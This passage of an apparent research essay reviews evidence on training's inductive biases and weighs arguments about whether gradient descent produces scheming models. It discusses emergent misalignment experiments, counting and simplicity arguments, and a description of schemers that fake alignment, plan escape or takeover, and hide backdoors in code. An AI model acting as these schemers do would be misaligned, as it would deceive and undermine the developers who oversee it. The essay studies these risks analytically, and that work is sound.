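The last method also gave the best accuracy, 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the same influences that improve generalisation also erase the effect of the starting weights. Developers want good generalisation, so this is evidence that well-tuned training has low path dependence. But two networks that both score 94.2% can make different mistakes, or behave differently on pictures unlike any in the test set. The experiment also varied only the size of the starting weights, one of many things that can affect the course of training.

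Evidence from inside networks, however, shows that the start of training has a lasting effect on the weights. Yunis copied partly trained networks and trained the copies separately. Copies that split off late enough ended up sharing the most important directions in their weights. Networks with different random starts didn't, even when they saw the same data in the same order. But different weights can compute the same function, so the effect on behaviour may be small.

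### Simplicity and speed along the way

Carlsmith argues that biases towards simplicity and speed can influence the path of training even when they don't determine its outcome. A bias towards simple goals could affect which goals a model forms early on, before it understands that it is in training. Later, if the model's goal doesn't yet earn the highest reward, the same bias could make SGD more likely to move the model towards a schemer's goal, while a bias against extra reasoning could make that less likely.

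Carlsmith defines the "easiest" change for SGD as, roughly, the one in the direction where reward rises most steeply. One argument for expecting schemers is that so many different goals would motivate scheming that one of them is probably close to the model's current goal. Carlsmith compares this to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. But earlier training has already pushed the model towards the behaviour that developers reward, so a model whose goal is to get round gold objects may need only a small change to pursue gold coins. Carlsmith finds the argument for schemers worrying but not decisive, partly because SGD has to reach a scheming goal through small changes that each increase reward.

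Whether an early lead lasts depends on what happens after the model reaches a high reward. Carlsmith describes two ways the lead could be lost. SGD might build a schemer first and then gradually turn it into a reward seeker, because the reward seeker needs less reasoning. It might also do the reverse, because the schemer's goal is simpler. Either change requires continuing pressure. In the two-cue example, nothing pushed the model to change once colour had brought the error to zero, so form could never catch up. Reward supplies the pressure if the second model earns more and small improvements lead towards it. If the two earn exactly the same, only an extra criterion, such as a weight penalty, can cause training to replace the model that came first.

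### Behaviour that training never samples

Reinforcement learning gives early behaviour a further advantage, because a model gets rewards only for what it actually does. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model chooses behaviour $a$, let $r(a)$ be its reward, and let $J$ be the model's average reward. If the model computes its probabilities from a score $z_a$ for each behaviour in the usual way, then

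$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,(r(a) - J)$$

The push towards a behaviour is its advantage over the average reward, multiplied by how often the model already chooses it. Suppose a model chooses almost equally between a behaviour that earns 0.9 and one that earns 0.5, and has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a third that earns 1. The average is about 0.7. The push towards the first behaviour is 0.1, and the push towards the third is 0.0000003, even though the third earns the most. As the first takes over, the average rises towards 0.9 and the third behaviour's advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1.

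In supervised learning, by contrast, the data supply the correct answer whether or not the model would have given it. The push towards that answer is $1 - \pi(a)$, which is largest when the model almost never gives it.

These figures are averages, but a real training run receives rewards only for the behaviours it samples. The chance of never trying a one-in-a-million behaviour in 100,000 attempts is about 90%. If the behaviour is never tried, its reward has no effect on training, however large. Its probability can still change indirectly, because behaviours share parameters and reinforcing a similar one may make it more likely.

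This could explain some of the differences that Hubinger mentions between identical runs. If a useful behaviour has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, it will never appear in about 37% of runs with 100,000 attempts. It will appear at least once in the others, and some of them may build on it. The runs have the same rewards and biases, and differ only in what the model happened to try.

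A simple behaviour benefits from this only if the starting model produces it more often than a complex behaviour. A model trained on human text may well be more likely to write a long, conventional answer than a short, odd one that would earn more reward.

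## What do experiments on language models show?

When developers further train a *pretrained* language model, which has already learned to predict text, on a narrower task, that model replaces the random network as the prior. A behaviour may then count as simple if it is close to something the model already represents. For example, a random network would have to learn what malice is before it could answer questions the way a malicious person would. A pretrained model has already learned this from human writing, so a small change to its parameters may be enough to produce such answers.

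A pretrained model is roughly like a mixture of many kinds of writer, each weighted by how common it was in the training text. Suppose that writers who give harmful advice about everything have a weight of one in 10,000, and writers who give harmful advice only about medicine have a weight of one in 10 million. Harmful medical answers fit both kinds equally well, so the first kind stays 1,000 times as likely as the second however many of these answers developers train on. That ratio comes from what people tend to write rather than from the length of any program.

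"Close to the pretrained model" can mean that the parameters have changed little or that the outputs have. A small change to the parameters can change the outputs a lot if it activates a concept that affects many answers.

### Why bad medical advice spreads

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to around 40% of general questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It occurs in several model families and with other kinds of harmful data, such as insecure code.

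The training examples fit both a general solution (give harmful answers to everything) and a narrow one (give harmful answers only about medicine). The narrow solution was hard to obtain. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work, because the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Reducing the bad advice to about a twelfth of the examples removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. A KL penalty that kept the model's answers on other subjects close to those of the original chat model did work.

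Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions for three kinds of small change to one layer of the network. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. A *rank-1 LoRA adapter* adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix, and a rank-32 adapter adds the sum of 32 such products. They rescaled each trained change to see how the training loss depended on its norm, and added random noise to see how quickly the loss rose.

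| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training | bad medical advice only | bad medical advice, with a KL penalty on other subjects |
| Bad answers to medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Lowest training loss after rescaling | lower | higher |
| Norm at that loss | smaller | typically larger |
| Effect of noise | loss rises more slowly | loss rises faster |

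When they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it went back to the general solution.

The general solution therefore had lower loss than the narrow one, so this is not a case of gradient descent favouring one of two solutions with equal loss. The view that simple models are favoured only because they earn more reward can explain this result, but it has to explain why a model that gives harmful answers to everything is better at predicting harmful medical advice than one that gives harmful answers only to medical questions. A reader of the post found this surprising, and one of the researchers replied that the narrow solution needs a filter to recognise medical questions, and that the filter's mistakes add heavily to the loss.

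Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85. The narrow model gives it 0.9 when its filter works, but only 0.001 on the 2% of medical questions that the filter misses. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.88. But the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which averages 0.16 for the general model and $0.98 \times 0.105 + 0.02 \times 6.91 = 0.24$ for the narrow one.

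The reader wasn't convinced, since language models are very good at telling when a question is medical and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The reader suggested a broader version of the explanation, in which a simpler policy performs better because training gets to a good version of it sooner, while a complicated policy works badly for a long time first. Simplicity would then matter through reward and speed of learning.

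The set-up may also have made the filter unusually hard to implement. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question is, so any filter has to come from how later layers respond to it. A rank-32 adapter is less constrained, and the general solution still did better there, but changing all the parameters might allow a narrow solution with loss as low as the general one's. The KL penalty may have kept the narrow models from reaching the lowest loss possible for a narrow solution.

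The experiment also can't rule out a criterion in addition to loss. The general solution achieves a better loss with a smaller change to the parameters, so a preference for small changes would favour it too. Its success therefore doesn't show whether loss, the size of the change, or both mattered.

The number of examples also mattered. When Soligo and colleagues trained repeatedly on only about four different examples with a rank-1 adapter, or 15 to 25 with a rank-32 adapter, the model could stay narrowly misaligned, though it gave bad medical advice much less often. This resembles the competition in grokking, where a general rule becomes more efficient than memorising once there are enough examples. Here the general rule was probably efficient from the start because pretraining had already built most of it.

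The general solution's outputs differed more from the chat model's than the narrow solution's did, with about twice the KL divergence even on medical questions. Fine-tuning produced a small change in parameters that had a large effect on behaviour.

### Searching for a safer model at the same loss

Another way to test the two readings is to look for fine-tuned models with the same training loss that behave differently outside their training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and better alignment than the other. The largest difference within such a pair shrank as they evaluated more answers, and they found no run that was meaningfully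 better aligned at a similar or lower loss.

In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This fits the contributors-to-reward reading but isn't a strong test of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that all the runs may have reached the same solution, and if so, the experiment never compared two solutions with equal loss. They cite a later paper by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which also found that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

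Zhang and colleagues also looked for the influence of the prior. A model's internal activations on a question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The fine-tuned models' scores on individual questions also tended to correlate weakly with those of the pretrained model (about 0.3 on average in the larger question sets). Different training data gave different patterns of misalignment, so the prior was only part of the explanation.

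They also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets made the models more broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers did so more. Good chemistry answers don't suggest a malicious writer, so some of the misalignment may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training rather than from fine-tuning activating a concept of malice.

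Betley and colleagues (2025) call a related effect "weird generalization", in which training on narrow behaviour leads to broader behaviour. Such results can show which explanation of the data a model adopts. To choose between the two readings, though, researchers also need to know what the model's loss would have been with the narrower explanation. Soligo and colleagues built the narrow model, so the two losses can be compared.

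### Does reinforcement learning stay close to its starting point?

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward produces exact ties more easily, because every acceptable answer earns full reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) concluded in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find the solutions whose outputs are closest to those of the starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a larger model on controlling a simulated robot arm. They trained some models by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning on correct examples. They repeated this with dozens of different settings and compared the best combinations of new and old abilities that each method achieved. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning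 kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot substantially more. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal representations less. On a scale where 1 means that the relationships between inputs are unchanged, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, so they tested the two features separately. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that used other models' answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning, even though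 it also made wrong answers less likely.

They studied the effect more closely in a small network that had to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The network answered with a digit, and any even answer counted as correct for an even digit. The further its outputs on this task moved from their starting point, the more it forgot about a separate task, recognising pictures of clothing. This movement, measured by KL divergence, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting here and 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning did even better than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the correct distribution closest to the starting model. Staying close to the starting model therefore limited forgetting, whichever training method was used.

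Suppose a model starts by giving correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. If we discard the wrong answers, A makes up two thirds of what remains and B one third. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions with perfect reward, this one is closest to the starting model. They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) converges to the closest perfect-reward distribution that the model can represent.

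*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) provides a formula that separates the movement needed for reward from the rest. Let $z$ be the starting model's success rate, $\alpha$ the trained model's, $P$ the starting distribution and $Q$ the trained one. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q, P) = \underbrace{\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{z} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-z}}_{\text{needed for success rate } \alpha} + \underbrace{\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(Q^+, P^+) + (1-\alpha) D_{\text{KL}}(Q^-, P^-)}_{\text{extra}}$$

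where $Q^+$ and $P^+$ are the distributions among correct answers only, and $Q^-$ and $P^-$ those among wrong ones. The extra part is zero only if training keeps the starting model's proportions within each group.

| Trained model | A | B | Wrong | Needed | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest perfect solution | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.11 | 1.10 |
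| Policy gradient, stopped at 99.9% success | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The last row assumes a very simple model, with one adjustable score for each answer and very small training steps. Its result differs from the closest solution because A starts twice as likely as B, so training raises A's score twice as fast at first. By the time the model is right 99.9% of the time, A is about ten times as likely as B. The convergence proof avoids this by assuming that the model fits the filtered distribution almost exactly after each round, which a single gradient step doesn't do. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet another of the proof's conditions.

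In either case, A and B earn the same reward, so reward doesn't explain the preference for A. This is good evidence that something besides reward matters, but the extra criterion is familiarity, not simplicity.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning does not hold reward equal in the same sense. If every training example shows answer B, a model that answers A has a high loss. Fine-tuning reduces that loss by moving the model away from A, even though A would earn full marks on the test.

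### On-policy data or a low learning rate?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. They also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the starting model had generated. According to the theory, this should cause very little forgetting, because the answers are samples from the closest perfect distribution, but it caused much more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain on the new task. A limited number of samples may represent that distribution badly, particularly if training goes over them more than once. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting.

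More recent experiments suggest that the learning rate may matter more than where the answers come from. Comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning usually change several things at once, including the objective. To avoid this, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". This made it possible to change which model wrote the training text while keeping everything else the same.

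The students' average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points with a rate five times as high. Using the student's own text instead of the teacher's made much less difference and gave no consistent advantage in accuracy or in preventing forgetting, though it did help the students with harder versions of an arithmetic task.

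These results don't directly contradict the explanation in *RL's Razor*, which depends on many solutions earning the same reward. A distillation objective specifies a probability for every possible next token, which leaves few equally good solutions for on-policy data to select among. But the results show that developers can't assume on-policy data will protect a model's earlier abilities.

They also provide separate evidence that reward isn't the only influence. With one version of the objective, accuracy on the target tasks stayed between 71% and 73% at both learning rates, yet the higher rate caused far more forgetting. The learning rate is part of the update rule, so something other than success on the task decided how the model behaved elsewhere. (Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal loss, so this isn't quite the test that the strong contributors-to-reward reading requires.)

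A poorly chosen learning rate could have exaggerated the forgetting in some earlier studies. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that some studies used a fixed training recipe and others chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone. This criticism applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning of the language models. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower rate, which reduced forgetting but led to worse performance on the new task, even with more training.

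The results of supervised fine-tuning also depend on which model wrote the examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training task, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in its examples. In its experiments, a Gemma model forgot much more than a Qwen model after both learned from examples written by a larger Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one test of difficult science questions.

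KL divergence may not fully explain forgetting either. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's existing circuits than supervised fine-tuning, but it learned the new task more slowly. Some of its advantage may therefore come from changing the model less in the time available.

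### Equal loss, different abilities

The experiments described so far started from a pretrained model. Pretraining can also produce models that have the same loss but differ in other ways. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they had chosen the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train networks until their loss was close to it. They then tested how useful each network's internal representations were for another task, identifying hidden grammatical categories.

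| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the least useful representations. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough transformer could implement it, though they didn't train one to do so. Ordinary training produced more useful representations, even though the loss doesn't favour them over the lookup table's. Accuracy on later tasks also kept improving when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger networks did better on those tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

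Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness. On a third task, the ordinary network scored 55.7% and the deliberately harmed one 50.2%. The loss was also flatter around the ordinary network, with a total curvature measure of 8.0 against 19.3. They proved that SGD drifts towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss, if its steps are small and the solutions form a smooth, connected set. The noise that drives this drift persists in language modelling, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which of several plausible words will come next. However, the theorem is about SGD, and the transformers in the table were trained with AdamW.

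The flattest solution also has simple parameters in one case that can be analysed exactly, a toy language of matching brackets. It needs only two neurons, which together count the brackets. Other solutions make the same predictions by combining many neurons with random weights. Only the flattest solution is sure to transfer to a related task with little further training.

These experiments hold reward fixed more strictly than most of the others, and they support the idea that gradient descent favours models by some criterion besides reward. But models with the lowest loss all make the same predictions about missing words, so the criterion affected only their internal representations. This changed performance only when someone used those representations for another task. Liu and colleagues also used simplified text because reaching the lowest possible loss on real text would take too much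 computation.

Later work on real language models found a more limited role for flatness. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on tasks from customers of their company, Baseten. For a given model, dataset and method, models with lower loss generally performed better on the task, and flatness did not reliably predict performance when the loss was the same.

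Flatness was more closely related to how well models kept their general abilities. In a comparison of eight models trained with either Muon or AdamW, the rank correlation between curvature and scores on a test of general instruction-following was −0.71, compared with −0.36 for loss. Eight models are too few to be conclusive. The Muon models were flatter and did better on the test for all four datasets, so some other effect of Muon could explain the correlation.

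A model with a higher pretraining loss can perform better after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in the strength of the weight penalty during pretraining. The loss on held-out text was 2.609 with a penalty of 0.1 and 2.706 with a penalty of 1.0. After the same fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the version with the larger penalty performed noticeably better.

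## What does each reading predict about a trained model?

None of these experiments trained a schemer, so predictions about scheming rest on arguments about what SGD favours. The best-known arguments concern how many goals would lead a model to scheme, how simple those goals can be, and how much extra reasoning scheming takes. The strength of each argument depends on whether SGD favours simplicity and speed only because they earn more reward.

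### Counting goals

If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a training saint has to want gold coins and a reward seeker has to want reward. A schemer can want almost anything, as long as having power later would help it get what it wants. According to the counting argument that Carlsmith examines, the models that earn high reward therefore include more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

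The strict version of this argument treats every high-reward model as equally likely. The contributors-to-reward reading can't justify that, because it makes no prediction about models with equal reward. On the extra-criteria reading, the strict version implies that SGD's biases favour all these models equally. That would be surprising, because random networks are much more likely to compute some functions than others.

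Carlsmith himself doubts the strict version because schemers as a class may differ from other models in ways that affect what SGD selects. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob chose a restaurant at random, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. If he chose a cuisine first and we don't know his tastes, the chance is closer to 50%. The number of restaurants still matters somewhat, since more restaurants mean more variety in quality, but it no longer determines the probability by itself.

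Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, on which the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight, unless there is a strong reason to rule it out, simply because a model could become a schemer in many ways. The number of ways matters. A model might also game its training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility the same weight, because so few goals lead to it. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal. It mostly expresses uncertainty about what SGD favours, so it works about equally well on either reading but doesn't yield a probability.

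### How quickly training can change the odds

Even if schemers vastly outnumber other models, that might not matter much. Carlsmith gives a made-up example in which the odds are $2^{100}$ to 1 in favour of schemers. Halving those odds 100 times makes them even. At one halving per training step, that takes 0.01% of a million-step run, and he understands that training a model with a trillion parameters may take more than a million steps.

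But the halvings have to remove a larger share of schemers than of non-schemers. If the two groups behave identically, a step that eliminates half the goals will eliminate about half of each group and leave the odds unchanged. The example therefore assumes that non-schemers have some advantage under SGD. Carlsmith thinks they plausibly do, because scheming takes extra reasoning.

A Bayesian learner shows how much depends on this assumption. If non-schemers have a loss that is lower by $\Delta L$ on each example, the odds in favour of schemers after $n$ examples are

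$$2^{b}\, e^{-n\Delta L}$$

where $b$ is the schemers' initial advantage in bits. The odds become even when $n = b \ln 2 / \Delta L$.

| Non-schemers' advantage in loss per example | Examples needed to cancel 10 bits | 100 bits | 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 693 | 6,931 | 693,147 |
| 0.0001 | 69,315 | 693,147 | 69 million |
| 0 | never | never | never |

For a Bayesian learner, enough data will overcome odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 against a model that steadily earns more reward. If two models earn the same reward, more data won't change the odds between them, whether they start 10 bits apart or 10,000. SGD only sometimes resembles a Bayesian learner, and it may not respond to a difference in reward as small as 0.0001, but the contrast between a small difference and none should still hold.

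In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes the same problem as being some number of bits "underwater". If the number is 10, he thinks a modest measure such as combining several models might be enough. If it is 10,000, developers may have to redesign training. He doesn't claim to know which number is closer.

### The simplicity argument

Hubinger's case for schemers imagines a model with a world model, a procedure for making plans and a goal. Every model that does well on a hard task has to understand the world and plan well, so he assumes that the first two parts are equally complex in all the candidates. In the sum

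$$K(\text{model}) = K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{planner}) + K(\text{goal})$$

only the last term then differs.

He compares the simplest possible goal for each of three kinds of model. The first has the developers' intended goal built in, so its parameters have to specify that goal completely. The second has a pointer to wherever the goal can be found in the world, such as what a certain person wants, so its parameters only have to specify the pointer. The third is a schemer, which needs only the simplest possible long-term goal. As the intended goal becomes more complicated, the first two become more complex while the schemer stays the same, so for a complicated enough goal, the schemer is the simplest of the three.

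Carlsmith replies that all the candidates store the concept of the intended goal anyway, so a simpler goal saves perhaps 50 parameters out of a trillion. He also points out that the intended goal might be to collect gold coins, which is much less complicated than human values. On the contributors-to-reward reading, such a small saving makes the simplicity argument very weak, since training would have to be extraordinarily strict for 50 parameters to affect the score.

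The extra-criteria reading could better support the argument, because 50 bits would be a large advantage if each bit halved a model's prior probability. But Carlsmith finds the consequences of such a strong preference hard to believe. If SGD very strongly favours simple goals, and the route that training takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest long-term goal available, even if it has nothing to do with training. His example is a model trained only on gold coins that ends up with the goal "maximize hydrogen". By the same logic, a model trained on coins and a model trained on chess should both end up with that goal, provided that their world models are equally good.

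Most stories about schemers involve goals with a clearer link to training, such as getting gold things for all time. These stories are easier to defend if whatever was prominent in training becomes simpler for the model to pursue. But the intended goal and the reward itself were also prominent, so they would become simpler too, and the schemer would lose much of its advantage.

A strong preference for simplicity also reduces the motive for scheming. Playing along with training makes sense for a model only if its goal will survive. A model that knows SGD will keep simplifying its goal therefore has less to gain by playing along. Hubinger answered that such a model could reason that the inductive biases might favour it, and that it should therefore also get a low loss. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would think this if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest.

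### The cost of scheming

Scheming takes extra thought, which Carlsmith divides into several tasks. A schemer has to work out that a high score serves its plans, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. In the meantime, it may also try to undermine its developers, for instance by hiding backdoors in the code it writes, and then it has to conceal what it has done.

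The first job may be easy, but Carlsmith thinks the second could be hard for models only somewhat better than humans, if developers watch them closely and set traps. He compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police control much of the information people see and constantly try to trick them into attempting one. A schemer that thinks about this too much neglects its task and loses reward, while waiting too long gives its developers time to solve the problem, perhaps with its help.

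On the contributors-to-reward reading, a schemer's extra thought counts against it only if that thought takes resources from the task. Undermining the developers reduces reward directly, because it departs from the behaviour that training rewards. But a schemer that waits quietly can behave exactly like a reward seeker and may lose almost no reward. This reading therefore predicts that training should discourage active sabotage much more than patient scheming.

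Carlsmith adds a more speculative argument of the same kind. A model that cares about its task might outperform one that does the task as a means to something else. He imagines two equally clever people stacking bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the money at the end to make paperclips. He would bet on the first to stack better, because someone who cares about bricks develops useful tastes and habits. He puts little weight on this argument, partly because people with purely practical motives often do very well.

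Overall, he judges that extra reasoning reduces reward by more than a simpler goal increases it, and he sees no reason to think that SGD favours simplicity strongly enough to reverse that conclusion. But he also thinks both effects could easily be lost in the noise of training. If they are, neither argument changes the probability we started with.

The extra-criteria version requires SGD to favour short computations even when a network has more layers than it needs. Hubinger accepts that a bias towards speed would work against schemers, but he doubts that developers can use one without making models generalise badly, because he thinks real-world data follow rules that are simple to state rather than quick to compute. As evidence, he cites a double-descent experiment on translation, in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data had the worst test loss. The objection that language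 models don't fit all their training data applies here too. The evidence is also ambiguous, because a smaller network can store less information as well as do less computation, so its poor results could equally count against a bias towards parameter simplicity.

The two readings also lead to different predictions about larger networks. If simplicity and speed matter only through reward, both should matter less in a larger network, where a few parameters or steps are a smaller share of the total. Hubinger instead expects larger networks to move further towards simplicity, because they have enough computation to run simple but slow algorithms. On his account, larger networks are more likely to be schemers.

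### Would the same argument predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise the counting argument with a parody. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because a network that generalises has to give the right answers on new inputs, while one that overfits can give any answers. By the counting argument's logic, SGD should therefore nearly always produce networks that overfit.

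They illustrate this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If SGD picked at random from all the functions that fit the examples, the network would typically get about one new sum in 20,000 right. But such networks do generalise, even though bad solutions exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on a test set, and found that these "poisoned" networks often lay close in parameter space to the good ones that SGD reaches.

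Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assume outcomes are equally likely just because we know of no reason to favour one. They apply this to the hazy version of the counting argument too, since people could once have argued, wrongly, that networks would overfit because there seemed to be "lots of ways" to do so. They also doubt that trained networks contain a separate goal that one could count or measure. They think a network learns many habits for different situations, and that "goal" is a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

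The main reply is that the parody wrongly counts functions, whereas Hubinger's argument is about parameter settings. Suppose a network's parameters hold 100 bits. A general rule might fix 40 of them and leave the other 60 free, so that $2^{60}$ settings follow the rule. Memorising the training examples might fix 70 bits, leaving 30 that determine the answers to everything else. There could then be up to $2^{30}$ functions that overfit and only one that generalises, but a random setting that fits the data would be $2^{30}$ times as likely to generalise as to overfit.

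Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, applied this to goals in a comment on the essay. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever comes next in memory will complete it. A simpler specification leaves more bits free, so counting goals gives the same result as measuring simplicity. If the intended goal fixes 20 bits and a schemer's goal has to fix only two, there are $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, schemers for every model with the intended goal.

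Each additional bit that a schemer needs for its deception would halve that number, so 18 bits would make the odds even. Byrnes replies that anyone asking about very powerful AI has already assumed a model that can plan and deceive, whatever its goals are. He accepts that the extra computation is some evidence against schemers, though he thinks that evidence may be infinitesimal. Belrose and Pope would object that the calculation assumes the network has a slot where a goal can go. They argue that a network does better by specialising in its task than by having such a slot.

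Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities contributes once each has its own weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also mentioned an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin was always on the right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin, though many stranger rules would also have fitted those levels.

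The success of deep learning shows that SGD favours some functions over others. It also supports the extra-criteria reading to some degree, since networks that memorise a fixed set of 992 sums can score as well on those sums as networks that learn to add. It is much weaker evidence about schemers, because a schemer also generalises well. A schemer would get new sums right and would differ from a training saint only when it saw a chance to gain power.

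It therefore matters whether SGD's biases favour schemers or other models, and Belrose and Pope believe they favour other models. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. They also say that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Both points rely on the extra-criteria reading, so that reading can work against schemers as well as for them. But networks do learn sharp distinctions when these earn reward, so neither point rules out scheming. The dispute continues, and *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the general form of the counting argument, including the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

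### Which abilities come first?

A different argument against schemers depends on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. To scheme, a model needs goals that extend beyond the current episode, and it needs to know that it is in training. Either one is useless for scheming without the other. Let $x$ be how far ahead the model's goals look and $y$ how well it understands its situation, and suppose that they affect reward by

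$$R = gxy - cx$$

where $g$ is the gain from playing along with training and $c$ is the cost of being distracted by the distant future. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = gy - c, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial y} = gx$$

When $x$ and $y$ are both zero, the first slope is negative and the second is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't push SGD to increase either, even if a model with large values of both would earn more reward.

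This changes if the model comes to understand its situation for some other reason. With $g = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, longer-term goals have a net benefit once $y$ is above 0.1. Hubinger expects something like this, because predicting text about machine learning teaches a model a lot about training, and acting in the world requires it to know its situation.

By then the model may understand what its developers want better than its own goals reflect. SGD can close this gap in two ways. It can point the model's goals at the model's existing concept of what the developers want, or it can make the existing goals long-term, so that the model does what the developers want as a way to achieve those goals. Hubinger thinks the second change is quicker, because a pointer is hard to get exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it needs many corrections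 before it gets every unusual case right. A model changed in the second way, called a schemer, needs none of these corrections, because it has a motive to use everything it knows about what training rewards.

Sceptics think the first change is quicker. A pretrained language model already has concepts such as following instructions and behaving ethically, and developers can tell it in plain words what they want. They also usually train it on short tasks before long ones, so it should come to pursue the intended goal before it has any long-term goals to protect. This disagreement is about which small change improves the score fastest, so knowing exactly how simple each finished model is wouldn't be enough to settle it.

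### When reward doesn't distinguish between motives

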